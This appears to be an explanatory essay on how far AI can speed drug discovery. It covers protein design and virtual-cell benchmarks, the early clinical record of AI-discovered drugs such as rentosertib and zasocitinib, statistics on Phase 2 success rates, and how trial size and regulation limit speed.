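Protein designers work in the opposite direction, choosing a target, such as a receptor on a cancer cell, and looking for a new protein that will stick to it. Mahajan, who used to design viruses for delivering gene therapies, says the best earlier method was brute force. Researchers generated hundreds of thousands of random protein fragments, used AlphaFold to predict how each one would fold together with the target, and kept those with the highest confidence scores. BindCraft, a newer program, does the same job with far less computing. Mahajan calls the reduced workload transformative for well-studied targets, but accepts that BindCraft may do poorly on proteins that have no fixed shape or that nobody has characterised.

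The hit rate, meaning the share of designs that stick when tested, varies greatly from one target to the next, as it did in Anthropic's test with Claude. If half of all designs stick, testing five is enough for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. If one in a hundred sticks, it takes about 300. The DNA for a small protein of 100 amino acids costs about $30, so the DNA would cost $150 in the first case and about $9,000 in the second. Both are small sums for a drug company, and a laboratory can test many designs at once. Better prediction saves money here, but the most valuable gain is reaching targets where the old methods fail. Mahajan points to early work on GPCRs, a family of receptors that are hard targets for phage display, a standard laboratory method that uses viruses to search huge collections of protein fragments for one that sticks.

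Antibody structures are harder to predict than those of many other proteins. The immune system makes antibodies to recognise germs, and drug companies turn them into medicines. An antibody binds its target mainly with a few flexible loops, which each person's immune cells reshuffle and mutate. The loops therefore have no long evolutionary record of which parts change together, so comparing proteins across species, which helps AlphaFold so much elsewhere, is less useful here.

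A designed protein that sticks to its target might still break down within minutes, never reach the diseased tissue or provoke an immune attack. For an ordinary drug, researchers still have to find out how the body absorbs it, how the liver breaks it down and whether it damages organs or DNA. A drug can also work on its target as intended and still be harmful. Nintil, a blog on science and technology, gives the example of an Alzheimer's drug that blocked its target, an enzyme called gamma secretase, but increased skin cancer.

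In a passage quoted by Nintil, Scannell and colleagues say that antibiotic screens of a few hundred compounds in live animals around 1930 were more productive than screens of about ten million compounds against single bacterial targets in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The later method was much faster and cheaper per compound, but it was a less direct test of whether a compound could treat an infection. A program that predicted binding perfectly would have the same weakness, because it could replace only the binding test.

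### Models that read DNA

Other models work on the genome. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, "reads and writes DNA", according to the institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026). Its developers trained it on genetic data from across the tree of life, much as others train a chatbot on text. Such a model learns which sequences evolution has kept. If a mutation turns a common sequence into one that rarely occurs in nature, it has a fair chance of being harmful. This could help doctors decide which of a patient's many mutations to investigate first.

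Knowing which DNA sequences evolution has preserved doesn't fully explain what a gene does in a particular patient. McCarty writes that biologists can read DNA better than they can understand it. One gene may encode a protein involved in dozens of processes. Every cell also folds about six feet of DNA into a tiny space, which brings distant stretches into contact, and some cancers and developmental disorders arise when the folding goes wrong. A liver cell and a brain cell contain nearly the same DNA but use it differently, so a model needs measurements from the cells themselves, as well as the sequence, to predict what a mutation will do in each.

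### The virtual cell and the average response

A virtual cell should answer questions such as which genes become more or less active when researchers turn down another gene. Researchers collect these answers mainly through an experiment called Perturb-seq. They use a form of CRISPR to turn down chosen genes in a large population of cells, usually one gene per cell, then count the RNA molecules in each cell to measure how active its genes are. *CellChain* (2026) lists the main public data sets, including a genome-scale screen and a collection called Tahoe-100M. Similar experiments can use drugs instead of gene changes.

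No laboratory can turn down every pair of genes in every type of cell. About 20,000 genes make some 200 million pairs, and the results differ between types of cell. *VCBench* (2026) points out that the effect of changing two genes often isn't the sum of the effects of changing each alone. A good model would predict the results that haven't been measured.

Such a model is hard to score because turning down almost any important gene disturbs a cell in partly the same way. A model that ignores which gene the researchers changed, and always predicts the average of the responses in its training data, will get many details right and may score well. A useful model must therefore predict better than this average does, and in several studies since 2025, large models trained on single-cell data have failed to do so.

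Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiModBench*, tested whether models could predict if the 100 genes that changed most in each experiment went up or down. On a line of human retinal cells, their best model beat the average by 2.31 percentage points, a gain that held over repeated splits of the data. There was no gain on a line of leukaemia cells, and the result on a third data set was inconclusive. The retinal result shows that models can learn some information about individual genes beyond the shared response. All the models tested were small statistical ones, so the largest published models might perform differently. The gain grew as the retinal model received more training data, but Huang and colleagues argue that the number of genes in the data matters less than whether some of them resemble the new one.

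They also shuffled the predictions so that each predicted change belonged to the wrong gene. Two common measures of accuracy didn't change, because they compare only the overall spread of large and small changes. A model could score well on them while getting every gene wrong, and its predictions would be useless to someone choosing a drug target.

Better scoring can also favour the large models. *VCBench* cites studies in which simple averages and linear models match or beat complex ones in some settings. It also cites evidence that measures focused on the effects specific to each change can reveal advantages of deep learning. The earlier failures therefore came partly from the models and partly from the tests. Neither result is enough to show that a model can replace the experiment.

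### A contest for virtual cells

Arc Institute set up the Virtual Cell Challenge to do for cells what CASP had done for proteins. For the first contest, in 2025, it measured about 300,000 human stem cells in which its scientists had turned down 300 different genes. More than 1,200 teams received some of the results for training and submitted predictions of the rest. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that models improved at telling the effects of different genes apart and at identifying which genes respond, but didn't consistently beat simple baselines on every measure. On the average error across all genes, almost every model did worse than the baseline.

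The contest's scoring was also easy to exploit. Entries lost no extra points for doing worse than the baseline on average error, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two measures. One team showed that a model could raise its score on telling genes apart just by making all its predicted changes larger. The winners, from the company BioMap Research, combined deep learning with plain statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in earlier experiments. A regression model first described in 1970 led the table for a while and finished 15th, according to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025). *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge* describes an academic team's model that took minutes to train.

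The organisers made the 2026 contest harder and closer to what biologists need. They provided no training set, and teams had to predict what happens when researchers turn down genes in six cell lines, given only measurements of those cells in their normal state. Many important cells, such as rare types and diseased cells that won't grow in a dish, are difficult or impossible to experiment on, so a model that could carry results over from other cells to these would be valuable. The final ranking combines six measures, which makes it harder to win by exploiting one. Final entries were due on 5 November, and the winners were due to be announced later that month. When it opened registration, the Arc Institute said it would be "pleasantly surprised" if anyone reached an AlphaFold-like level in 2026.

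Predicting how a cell will respond is harder than AlphaFold's task of predicting a protein's shape. A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, but a cell's response also depends on its type, history and surroundings. Laboratories measure different genes with different methods, and there is still no agreed score like CASP's. More Perturb-seq data would help with the first two problems, so McCarty expects experiments to come before a reliable virtual cell.

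### From a cell to a patient

Hassabis hopes that a virtual cell will predict the effects of treatments before they reach a patient, and that the process will produce dozens of drugs a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Inside Big Pharma and VC’s big bet on AI*). But a cell in a dish has no liver, immune system or blood supply, and cells behave differently outside an organ. Even a perfect model of such a cell would predict only the result in the dish, which is often a poor guide to what happens in people.

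Nintil compares this problem to building self-driving cars. Engineers can train a car's software on huge amounts of real driving and in simulators that closely match the road. Nobody has a comparable simulator for the human body, where infections develop over days and ageing over decades. Researchers also can't give random drugs to millions of people to collect data. Natural genetic differences provide some of the missing evidence, because a person born with a weakened gene resembles someone who has taken a drug against it for life. But this works only for genes that vary between people, and a lifelong difference may not match the effect of a drug started at 60.

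Fiona Marshall, who heads biomedical research at Novartis, told Lichtenberg's magazine that AI could eventually cut the average time to discover a drug by five years, but that it couldn't bypass human safety trials. That would be a large change, but if trials stayed as long as they are, most drugs would still take seven to ten years to reach patients.

### When a prediction is enough

How accurate a prediction must be depends on what happens when it is wrong. In Greka's kidney project, the team used the structure AlphaFold predicted to design a compound, then tested the compound in cells. If the structure had been wrong, the test would probably have shown it within weeks, so it was reasonable to skip measuring the structure. Sanofi's decision to skip a dose-selection study is riskier, because the next check is a larger and more expensive trial in people. The prediction can still be worth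 using, but the company needs stronger evidence for the dose before relying on it.

Prediction can replace an experiment when the model was trained on many similar examples, its inputs include the factors that determine the answer, and someone has tested it on unpublished results of the same kind. Predicting the shape of an ordinary protein usually meets these conditions. Predicting a protein's shape with a new drug attached meets them less often, and predicting a drug's effect on an unfamiliar type of cell doesn't yet meet them.

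A model that falls well short of this standard can still be very good at choosing experiments. Suppose a company has 100,000 compounds, of which 100 bind to its target. The model picks out 80 of these, along with 1 percent of the rest, which adds 999 false hits. Only about 7 percent of its picks are right, so the company still has to test them in the laboratory. But it can test 1,079 compounds instead of 100,000 and find 80 percent of the ones that bind.

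Prediction that reduces the number of experiments doesn't make any single one faster. It saves time when each experiment has to wait for the last one. If the experiments could all run at the same time, running fewer would save money and animals but hardly any time. To eliminate the wait for animals, researchers would have to replace the animal study itself, which would require a model already checked against many animals, or preferably many people.

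## Do drugs found with AI succeed more often in people?

AI can save a company most of its screening by predicting which compounds bind to a target, but nearly all of those compounds would still fail as medicines. Only about one drug in ten gets through human trials, so AI would help patients more by raising that share than by designing molecules faster. So far, only a few AI-discovered drugs have finished the trials that could show whether AI improves the success rate.

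### Why a better test beats more testing

Companies can't try every compound in people, so they rely on stand-ins such as a binding test, cells in a dish or a mouse with something like the disease. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley treat predictive validity, or how well a stand-in predicts results in people, as a correlation. Suppose a company could rank all its candidates twice, by their score on a test and by how well each would do in patients. The correlation would be 1 if the two rankings matched and 0 if the test did no better than chance.

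In the model, the candidates' scores follow a bell curve. The company keeps the candidates that score best on the test, and some of these work in people. If it screens more candidates, it can keep the best in 10,000 instead of the best in 1,000. The table uses invented numbers to show what share of the chosen candidates would work in people, assuming that one in 100 of all candidates would.

| Correlation between test and patients | Best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 10,000 | Best 1 in 100,000 |
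|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 52% | 67% |

With a correlation of 0.4, screening ten times as many compounds raises the share from 14 to 21 percent. A test with a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 23 percent without extra screening, and one with a correlation of 0.6 raises it more than screening a hundred times as many compounds would. Scannell and Bosley found that a 0.1 change in correlation outweighed a tenfold change in screening over much of the range they tried. They suspect most drug researchers would dismiss such a change as noise.

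Adding more tests only partly makes up for poor ones. In another of their examples, where one candidate in ten would succeed, a company with a single test at 0.9 has to screen 14 candidates for each success it finds, while a company that uses three tests in a row, each at 0.6, has to screen 70. A second test can even make the choices worse if it mostly repeats the first and predicts results in patients poorly. AI could easily add a test of this kind. A model trained to predict results in cells will tend to match experiments in cells and miss the same things, so it could speed up the search without improving the pass rate in people.

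Scannell and Bosley use the same idea to explain part of Eroom's law. Once a good laboratory model has led to good drugs for a disease, companies move on to diseases that remain untreated, often because the models for them are poor. The University of Oxford's *Better engine, worse compass* describes the result as fast research that often leads nowhere.

This explanation is still a hypothesis, supported by simulations rather than measured correlations. In a later review, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues say that companies neglect predictive validity partly because it is hard to measure before a project succeeds or fails. Drug approvals picked up from about 2012, which Scannell and Bosley credit to better models for certain cancers and for rare diseases with simple genetic causes. AI might bring similar improvements by helping companies choose better targets or match drugs to the right patients,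 but only trials can show whether it has.

### The pipeline in late 2026

No AI-discovered drug has been approved. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) found none with full FDA approval as of October, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on 18 November, lists none either.

The most widely cited count of drugs in trials is a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, which *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises. They examined the pipelines of more than 100 "AI-native" biotechs (companies built around AI from the start) and found 75 drugs that had entered human trials since 2015. In 2023, 67 were still in trials, about 1 percent of all drugs in clinical development. Only ten of the 75 had Phase 2 results.

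Any count of AI-discovered drugs depends on the definition. Jayatunga and colleagues included molecules and vaccines that AI had designed, drugs aimed at targets that AI had chosen, and existing drugs for which AI had found a new use. Under this definition, ripasudil, the glaucoma drug that Robin proposed for macular degeneration, would count if someone tested it in patients with that disease. No regulator keeps an official list, and the FDA's draft guidance on AI leaves out AI used only in early discovery, so analysts compile their lists from company announcements. The FDA has reported more than 1,500 AI-related submissions, according to PYMNTS, but that figure is not a count of AI-discovered drugs.

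Isomorphic Labs, the DeepMind offshoot, hasn't yet added to the evidence. According to IntuitionLabs, it works on partners' drug programmes rather than running its own trials. In 2024 it announced agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis worth nearly $3 billion in total, but the two companies paid only $82.5 million of that up front, and the rest depends on drugs reaching agreed milestones. Dogum reports that Isomorphic raised $5 billion in 2026.

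### Rentosertib: AI chose the target and the molecule

The best test so far of AI-led discovery is rentosertib, a pill from the company Insilico Medicine. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which the lungs scar for no known reason. Insilico says its AI system PandaOmics identified the protein TNIK as the target, and another system, Chemistry42, generated and refined the molecule that blocks it. A lead investigator on the trials says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before, although it acts in signalling pathways that biologists already associated with scarring.

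In the Phase 2a trial, researchers randomly assigned 71 patients at more than 20 hospitals in China to take rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who got which. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo, a difference of about half a cup.

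That is a promising result in a disease where lung capacity normally declines. But the 71 patients were split between a placebo group and several dose groups, so only a fraction took the highest dose, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years. Striking results from small trials also tend to shrink when the trials are repeated, because companies follow up the trials that went well, and some of those went well by luck. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, calls the result promising but says it needs to be confirmed in larger groups.

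Insilico announced the Phase 3 trial on 7 July 2026 and treated the first patient on 9 September. The trial will compare the drug with placebo in 320 patients at 47 centres in China over a year, and its main measure is loss of lung capacity. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. If the drug works, it will show that AI can find a useful target that people had overlooked. But the pace of medicine depends more on how often AI can do this, which one drug can't show.

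### Zasocitinib: a better molecule for a known target

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is closer to approval. In two large trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. In another trial, Takeda compared it with deucravacitinib, an approved pill that acts on the same protein, TYK2. More than 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the share on deucravacitinib. The FDA accepted Takeda's application in September 2026 and should decide in the first quarter of 2027.

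People who know the history of zasocitinib object to some news outlets calling it an AI-designed pill. The biotech company Nimbus developed it with Schrödinger, a maker of chemistry software, starting around 2016. They used a physics-based method that simulates the forces between atoms to predict whether a small change to a molecule will make it bind more tightly to its target. Nimbus combined this with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. The drug's target, the protein TYK2, was already known, and Bristol Myers Squibb won approval in 2022 for deucravacitinib, which acts on the same protein. Peter Tummino, who heads research at Nimbus, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020.

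If the FDA approves the drug, whether it counts as the first AI-discovered drug will depend on the definition. For the pace of medical progress, it matters more that computation helped produce a much better drug for a target that people had already proved. Patients benefit from the better drug, but the proven target removed most of the uncertainty that makes drugs fail.

GB-0895, an antibody from Generate Biomedicines for severe asthma, is a similar case. The company says it used AI to make the antibody bind very tightly and last longer in the body, so that patients need an injection only every six months. It blocks TSLP, as an existing asthma drug does. Each of its two Phase 3 trials will enrol 786 people, and the main results should arrive in late 2028 or early 2029.

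### REC-994 and other failures

Recursion, the company that searches for drugs by photographing cells, developed REC-994 to treat a rare disease in which fragile clusters of blood vessels form in the brain. An early Phase 2 result looked positive, but Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. *AI in Drug Discovery* attributes the decision to limited efficacy. This is a reason for caution about rentosertib, which also has one encouraging result from a small trial.

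Other drugs failed in different ways. Exscientia stopped work on a drug that blocks a protein called A2A after a competitor's data suggested that the approach had little effect. In that case the molecule may have been fine and the target wrong. BenevolentAI cut 30 percent of its staff after its lead drug didn't work. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a candidate for the nerve disease ALS, and it failed to get beyond an early trial, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

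Developers can also drop a drug that has not failed a test. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug that its developers dropped after Phase 1 although it seemed safe. It counts as a success if success means completing a phase safely, but not if it means moving on to the next phase. With so few drugs, the choice of definition can shift the overall success rate by several percentage points.

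These failures don't show that AI is useless, because even if it doubled the share of drugs that reach approval, about four in five would still fail. To detect an improvement, analysts have to compare AI-discovered drugs with similar drugs found in other ways.

### Is 45 percent against 29 a real difference?

The most optimistic comparison is between success rates in Phase 2, where most drugs fail. According to PYMNTS, AI-native biotechs get 45 percent of their drugs past Phase 2, compared with 29 percent across the industry, though the figure is based on limited clinical data. If the 45 percent came from 9 of 20 drugs, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 68 percent. It would take about 40 drugs for a result of 45 percent to clearly rule out a true rate of 29 percent, and about 70 for a study to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

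In December 2025, the financial data company PitchBook made a similar comparison in its *2026 Healthcare Outlook*, where Wright, DeGagne and colleagues (2025) said that AI might double the historical success rate of trials. According to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, 40 percent of AI-native companies' drugs passed Phase 2, compared with the same 29 percent for the industry, but the 40 percent figure is based on just 10 completed trials.

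Those numbers match the 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, in which 4 of 10 drugs succeeded in Phase 2, so PitchBook was probably using the same drugs. With 4 successes in 10, the true rate could be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. One more success would raise the observed rate to 5 of 11, or 45 percent.

The two analyses also disagree about whether a 40 percent success rate in Phase 2 is good. Jayatunga and colleagues considered it normal because they put the historical rate at about 40 percent. PitchBook considered it an advantage because it used a historical rate of 29 percent. The same result would look poor against the 58 percent rate that Wong and colleagues found. Researchers need to agree on a comparison rate before they can say whether AI-discovered drugs do better.

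Roland makes the fairest comparison, using IQVIA Institute data on drugs from small companies with verified AI involvement and drugs from other small companies that hadn't used AI. Over the latest three years, 75 percent of the AI-assisted drugs passed Phase 1, substantially more than in the other group. In Phase 2 the groups did about equally well, and too few drugs had finished Phase 3 to compare. The AI group was small, and success rates across the whole industry hadn't changed.

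| Analysis | AI drugs that passed Phase 1 | AI drugs that passed Phase 2 | Comparison for Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | about 40%, historical |
| PitchBook, 2025 | 80–90% | 40%, from 10 trials | 29%, industry |
| Roland, 2026 | 75% | about equal to comparison | small companies without AI |
| PYMNTS, 2026 | not given here | 45% | 29%, industry |

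The Phase 1 advantage is probably real. With 21 successes out of 24, the true rate is likely above 68 percent, which is slightly higher than the rate in the broad counts of all drugs. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains why an advantage might appear in Phase 1 and vanish in Phase 2. Phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body absorbs and clears it, and AI has many examples of these properties to learn from. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and data on that are scarce. Michael Levitt, who shared a Nobel Prize for computer models of chemistry, said in Shanghai that "we don't have good computer models for patients", according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*.

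### Easier targets

Even the Phase 1 advantage may reflect which projects AI companies choose. Bender and colleagues, whose objection appears in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, point out that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Roland's data fit this, since the largest group in his comparison was drugs whose molecules were designed with AI, typically for a known target. Fewer drugs had targets that were found with AI.

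Choosing proven targets could produce the 45 percent by itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 45 percent of drugs for proven targets and 20 percent of drugs for new targets pass Phase 2, whoever designs them. If 36 percent of the industry's drugs are for proven targets, its overall rate is 29 percent. A company that works only on proven targets would get 45 percent, even if its AI contributed nothing. A fair test therefore has to match drugs by target as well as by company size.

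People inside the field are often more cautious than its investors. Ren Feng, co-chief executive of Insilico, told a Chinese news outlet that AI-developed drugs haven't yet shown a higher success rate than conventional ones, mainly because too few have finished late-stage trials. According to the published trial of rentosertib, Insilico's own drug, AI-discovered drugs had also failed Phase 2 at rates similar to others. Ren would benefit from claiming the opposite, which makes his view more credible than the headline figures. BCC Research, a market research firm, has claimed that approval rates for "AI-validated targets" have risen to about 20 percent. No AI-discovered drug has been approved, so that figure must be a projection or use a much looser definition.

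### What a higher pass rate would be worth

If the 45 percent were real and nothing else changed, each drug entering trials would be about 1.55 times as likely to reach approval, so 100 programmes that would have produced ten medicines would produce 15 or 16. PitchBook estimates a larger rise, from 8 to 18 percent, which is about what you get by multiplying its Phase 1 and Phase 2 advantages together. Roland's figures support a smaller gain of about a fifth more approvals per drug, if his comparison group passed Phase 1 at the 63 percent rate of the older industry count and the later phases stayed the same.

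That condition may not hold, because a company that needs to raise money may move a weak drug from Phase 2 to Phase 3, where it would fail at the most expensive stage. More approvals also don't guarantee a proportional increase in benefit to patients. If AI mostly improves drugs for proven targets, many of the extra medicines will treat diseases that already have treatments. Some will be much better than the existing drugs, as zasocitinib seems to be, but they won't help people whose diseases have no good target.

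These results also mostly reflect old technology. At the usual pace, a drug takes about six years to complete Phases 1 and 2, so drugs finishing Phase 2 in 2026 typically entered trials around 2020, before AlphaFold's database of predicted structures existed. Their results are poor evidence about today's tools and almost no evidence about the powerful AI in Amodei's forecast. Trial results for drugs designed with today's tools will also take years, since a drug that a company began designing in late 2026 might reach trials in 2028 and finish Phase 2 in about 2034.

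## How short can human trials become?

The 2034 estimate assumes that trials stay as long as they are now, but Amodei expects them to get much shorter. He thinks trials are slow largely because researchers have to evaluate drugs that "barely work". He writes that the average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so only a huge study can show whether patients benefit. For a drug that works very well, he suggests about a year "end-to-end". Teslo attributes the one-year figure to Amodei's February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, but in the transcript Patel supposes a year, and Amodei says only that trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast".

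### How many patients a trial needs

A trial has to separate a drug's effect from luck. Researchers usually choose its size so that a useless drug has only a 5 percent chance of producing a convincing difference (5 percent significance) and a drug that works as well as they hope has an 80 percent chance of doing so (80 percent power). If a share $p_1$ of patients respond to the old treatment and a share $p_2$ to the new one, the number of patients in each group is about

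$$n = \frac{7.85 \times [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

| Response to old treatment | Response to new drug | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 6,500 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 20% | 60% | 20 |

Halving a drug's effect roughly quadruples the number of patients a trial needs, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the effect. Ten hospitals that each enrol three patients a month would need 19 months to fill two groups of 290, but about six weeks to fill two groups of 20. A more effective drug would shorten recruitment without any change in the law.

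### What a strong effect leaves unchanged

Zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill, has the kind of effect Amodei has in mind. About a dozen patients per group would have been enough to show that it clears skin better than a placebo. Takeda still ran two large trials because it also had to look for harms, and it had to wait 16 weeks to see how well each patient's skin cleared.

Detecting rare harms takes many patients, however well the drug works. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing no case among *n* patients is 0.999 to the power of *n*, which falls to 5 percent at about 3,000 patients. Researchers must therefore treat about 3,000 people without a single case to be 95 percent confident that the risk is below one in 1,000. A trial with 20 people on the drug could miss a harm that affects one in ten.

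Some harms also take time to appear. Guidelines that American, European and Japanese regulators adopted in the 1990s cover drugs meant for long-term use in diseases that aren't life-threatening. They call for about 1,500 people to take such a drug before approval, including at least 100 for a full year, so the whole process must last more than a year. Even a superb pill of this type would take two and a half years if the company needed six months to find a safe dose, three months to recruit, a year to treat everyone and three months to analyse the results, and the regulator took six months to review them.

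Trials lasting two and a half years would still be four times as fast as the recent median of ten years, and that may be fast enough for Amodei's forecast. If laboratory work before the trials took another year and a half, treatments would arrive four years after discovery. If discovery ran ten times as fast from the start, a decade would bring 64 years' worth of treatments, four in the first four years and 60 in the last six.

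Regulators could approve drugs faster by requiring less safety evidence beforehand and watching for rare harms afterwards. They already do this for fatal diseases, where patients can reasonably accept an unknown risk. The trade-off is worse for someone with mildly raised blood pressure, who feels well without treatment and may take a pill for 30 years.

### Good drugs that companies don't develop

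Osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mainly in women after menopause, is a useful test because researchers already have something like the reliable predictions that AI is supposed to provide. Rats lose bone much as these women do after their ovaries are removed, and drugs that help the rats usually help people. According to Teslo, osteoporosis drugs pass Phase 3 trials 83.7 percent of the time, compared with about 57.8 percent for drugs across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drug candidates are in late-stage development.

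She blames the three-to-five-year trials, which typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. They are large because the outcome is rare. Suppose 2 percent of women on a placebo break a hip within three years, and a drug prevents 30 percent of those fractures. The formula then gives about 7,300 women per group, or 14,600 in all. If the drug prevented 70 percent, about 1,000 per group would be enough. A much better drug would make the trial far cheaper, but the company would still have to wait for fractures to occur.

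The cost of trials is probably only part of the explanation. Several osteoporosis drugs are now cheap generics, so a new one has to be clearly better to recover its development costs. Competition with good drugs also makes trials larger. If the first excellent drug for a disease raises the response rate from 20 to 60 percent, 20 patients per group can be enough to show it. A second drug that raises the rate from 60 to 70 percent needs about 350 per group if researchers compare it with the first. Amodei's scenario, in which good drugs arrive in large numbers, would lead to many such comparisons.

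### Measuring something sooner

Researchers can measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. Density is a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that regulators accept in place of the outcome that matters. If a drug raised density by 3 percent in a year, and the change had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across women, a trial would need only about 28 women per group to detect the effect.

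A drug may improve the measurement without helping the patient. In a trial published in 1990, sodium fluoride raised the density of women's spines by 35 percent over four years, but it didn't significantly reduce spinal fractures, and the women taking it broke other bones more often. Novartis's pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood. But in September 2026 the company said the drug hadn't cut the risk of a major heart attack or stroke in a late-stage trial, KSL reports.

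To trust a surrogate, researchers need many finished trials that recorded both the early measurement and the later outcome. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials. She says it was held up because different companies held the trial data, nobody had much reason to pay for work that would help every competitor, and the FDA's process was long and opaque, rather than because of the science. AI could help pool and analyse such data, or find better measurements, but companies would first have to share their records.

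Surrogates also affect which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found the FDA relied on quick surrogates in roughly 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private investment. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment in it by 7 to 23 percent, partly because the company keeps more of its patent life. If AI multiplied the number of good candidates and trials stayed slow, companies would probably favour diseases with quick surrogates even more.

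### The COVID-19 vaccines, step by step

Amodei's best example of a fast trial is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19. The nine months he cites match the time from Moderna's first human dose, on 16 March 2020, to the FDA's emergency authorisation on 18 December. Emergency authorisation requires less evidence than full approval, which Pfizer's vaccine received only in August 2021.

| Step | What happened in 2020 |
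|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Already done: research on related coronaviruses had pointed to the spike protein |
| Tests in animals | Overlapped: Moderna dosed volunteers before it had finished testing protection in animals |
| Phases 1 to 3 | Overlapped: the large trials began on 27 July, while researchers were still following the first volunteers |
| Large randomised trial | Kept: about 30,000 people for Moderna and 44,000 for Pfizer |
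| Safety follow-up | Shortened: a median of two months after the second dose |
| Manufacturing | Overlapped: companies made doses before they knew the vaccines worked |
| Review | Shortened: three weeks for Pfizer's emergency application |

Companies saved most of the time by starting each step before the previous one had finished, which is expensive when a drug fails. The US government committed more than $10 billion, much of it for factories and doses that would have been worthless if the vaccines hadn't worked. Some vaccines failed, including both of Merck's candidates, which it abandoned in January 2021.

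The trials were also quick because infections were common. Pfizer's final analysis counted 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 of them in the placebo group. Had infections been a tenth as common, the same trial would have needed about ten times as many people or ten times as long. Companies can't create such a high rate of new cases for trials in osteoporosis or dementia.

Because of the shorter follow-up, researchers learned less about the vaccines' effects. After authorisation, the companies offered their vaccines to volunteers who had received the placebo, which ended the clean comparison of long-term effects. Doctors discovered only during the rollout that the vaccines inflame the heart muscle in roughly one in 10,000 boys in their late teens after the second dose. Even if all of the roughly 22,000 people who received Pfizer's vaccine in the trial had been boys of that age, researchers would have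 expected only about two cases.

Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the Covid vaccines in about two months. Pfizer gave its two doses three weeks apart and counted infections starting a week after the second, so four weeks passed before any volunteer could contribute to the main result. A decision within two months would have had to rely on antibody levels, when nobody knew which level protected people, or on deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers. There was still a serious case for moving faster, since more than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid by December.

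Other drug developers could also overlap their trial phases, and better drugs would make this cheaper. In the industry count, about 70 percent of programmes fail Phase 2, and a company that has already started Phase 3 when this happens wastes the money it spent on it. If AI raised the pass rate to 80 percent, companies would waste that money only 20 percent of the time. This weakens Teslo's distinction between a drug's chance of success and the speed of its trial, because a company that is confident in its drug can afford to run the phases together.

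### New rules in the United States and Australia

In the 2026 interview, Amodei said that regulators may not need "all this superstructure" if AI produces drugs whose benefits are plain. American officials have begun to remove some of it. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2026), Vinay Prasad and Marty Makary, then two of the FDA's leaders, announced the best-known change, which would replace the traditional requirement of two trials with one large trial plus supporting evidence. They estimated that one such trial costs $30 million to $150 million, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*.

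The change is smaller than it sounds. Congress explicitly allowed approvals of this type in 1997, and 66 percent of the new drugs that the FDA's main drug centre approved in 2024 relied on one trial, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. Companies also often run their two trials at the same time, so dropping one reduces cost and the number of patients needed more than it shortens development. The status of the change is also uncertain, because both men have left the agency and a revised draft of the FDA's guidance doesn't explicitly endorse the single-trial default, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026).

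Whether one trial is enough depends on how good the candidate drugs are. At the usual 5 percent threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of looking beneficial in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of looking beneficial in both of two trials. Suppose companies test 100 drugs, of which ten work. With 80 percent power, a one-trial rule would let through eight good drugs and about two useless ones, while a two-trial rule would let through six good ones and almost no useless ones. If 50 of the 100 worked, a one-trial rule would let through 40 good drugs and about one useless one. So if AI improves the candidates, the case for a single trial gets stronger, though regulators would first need evidence of the improvement.

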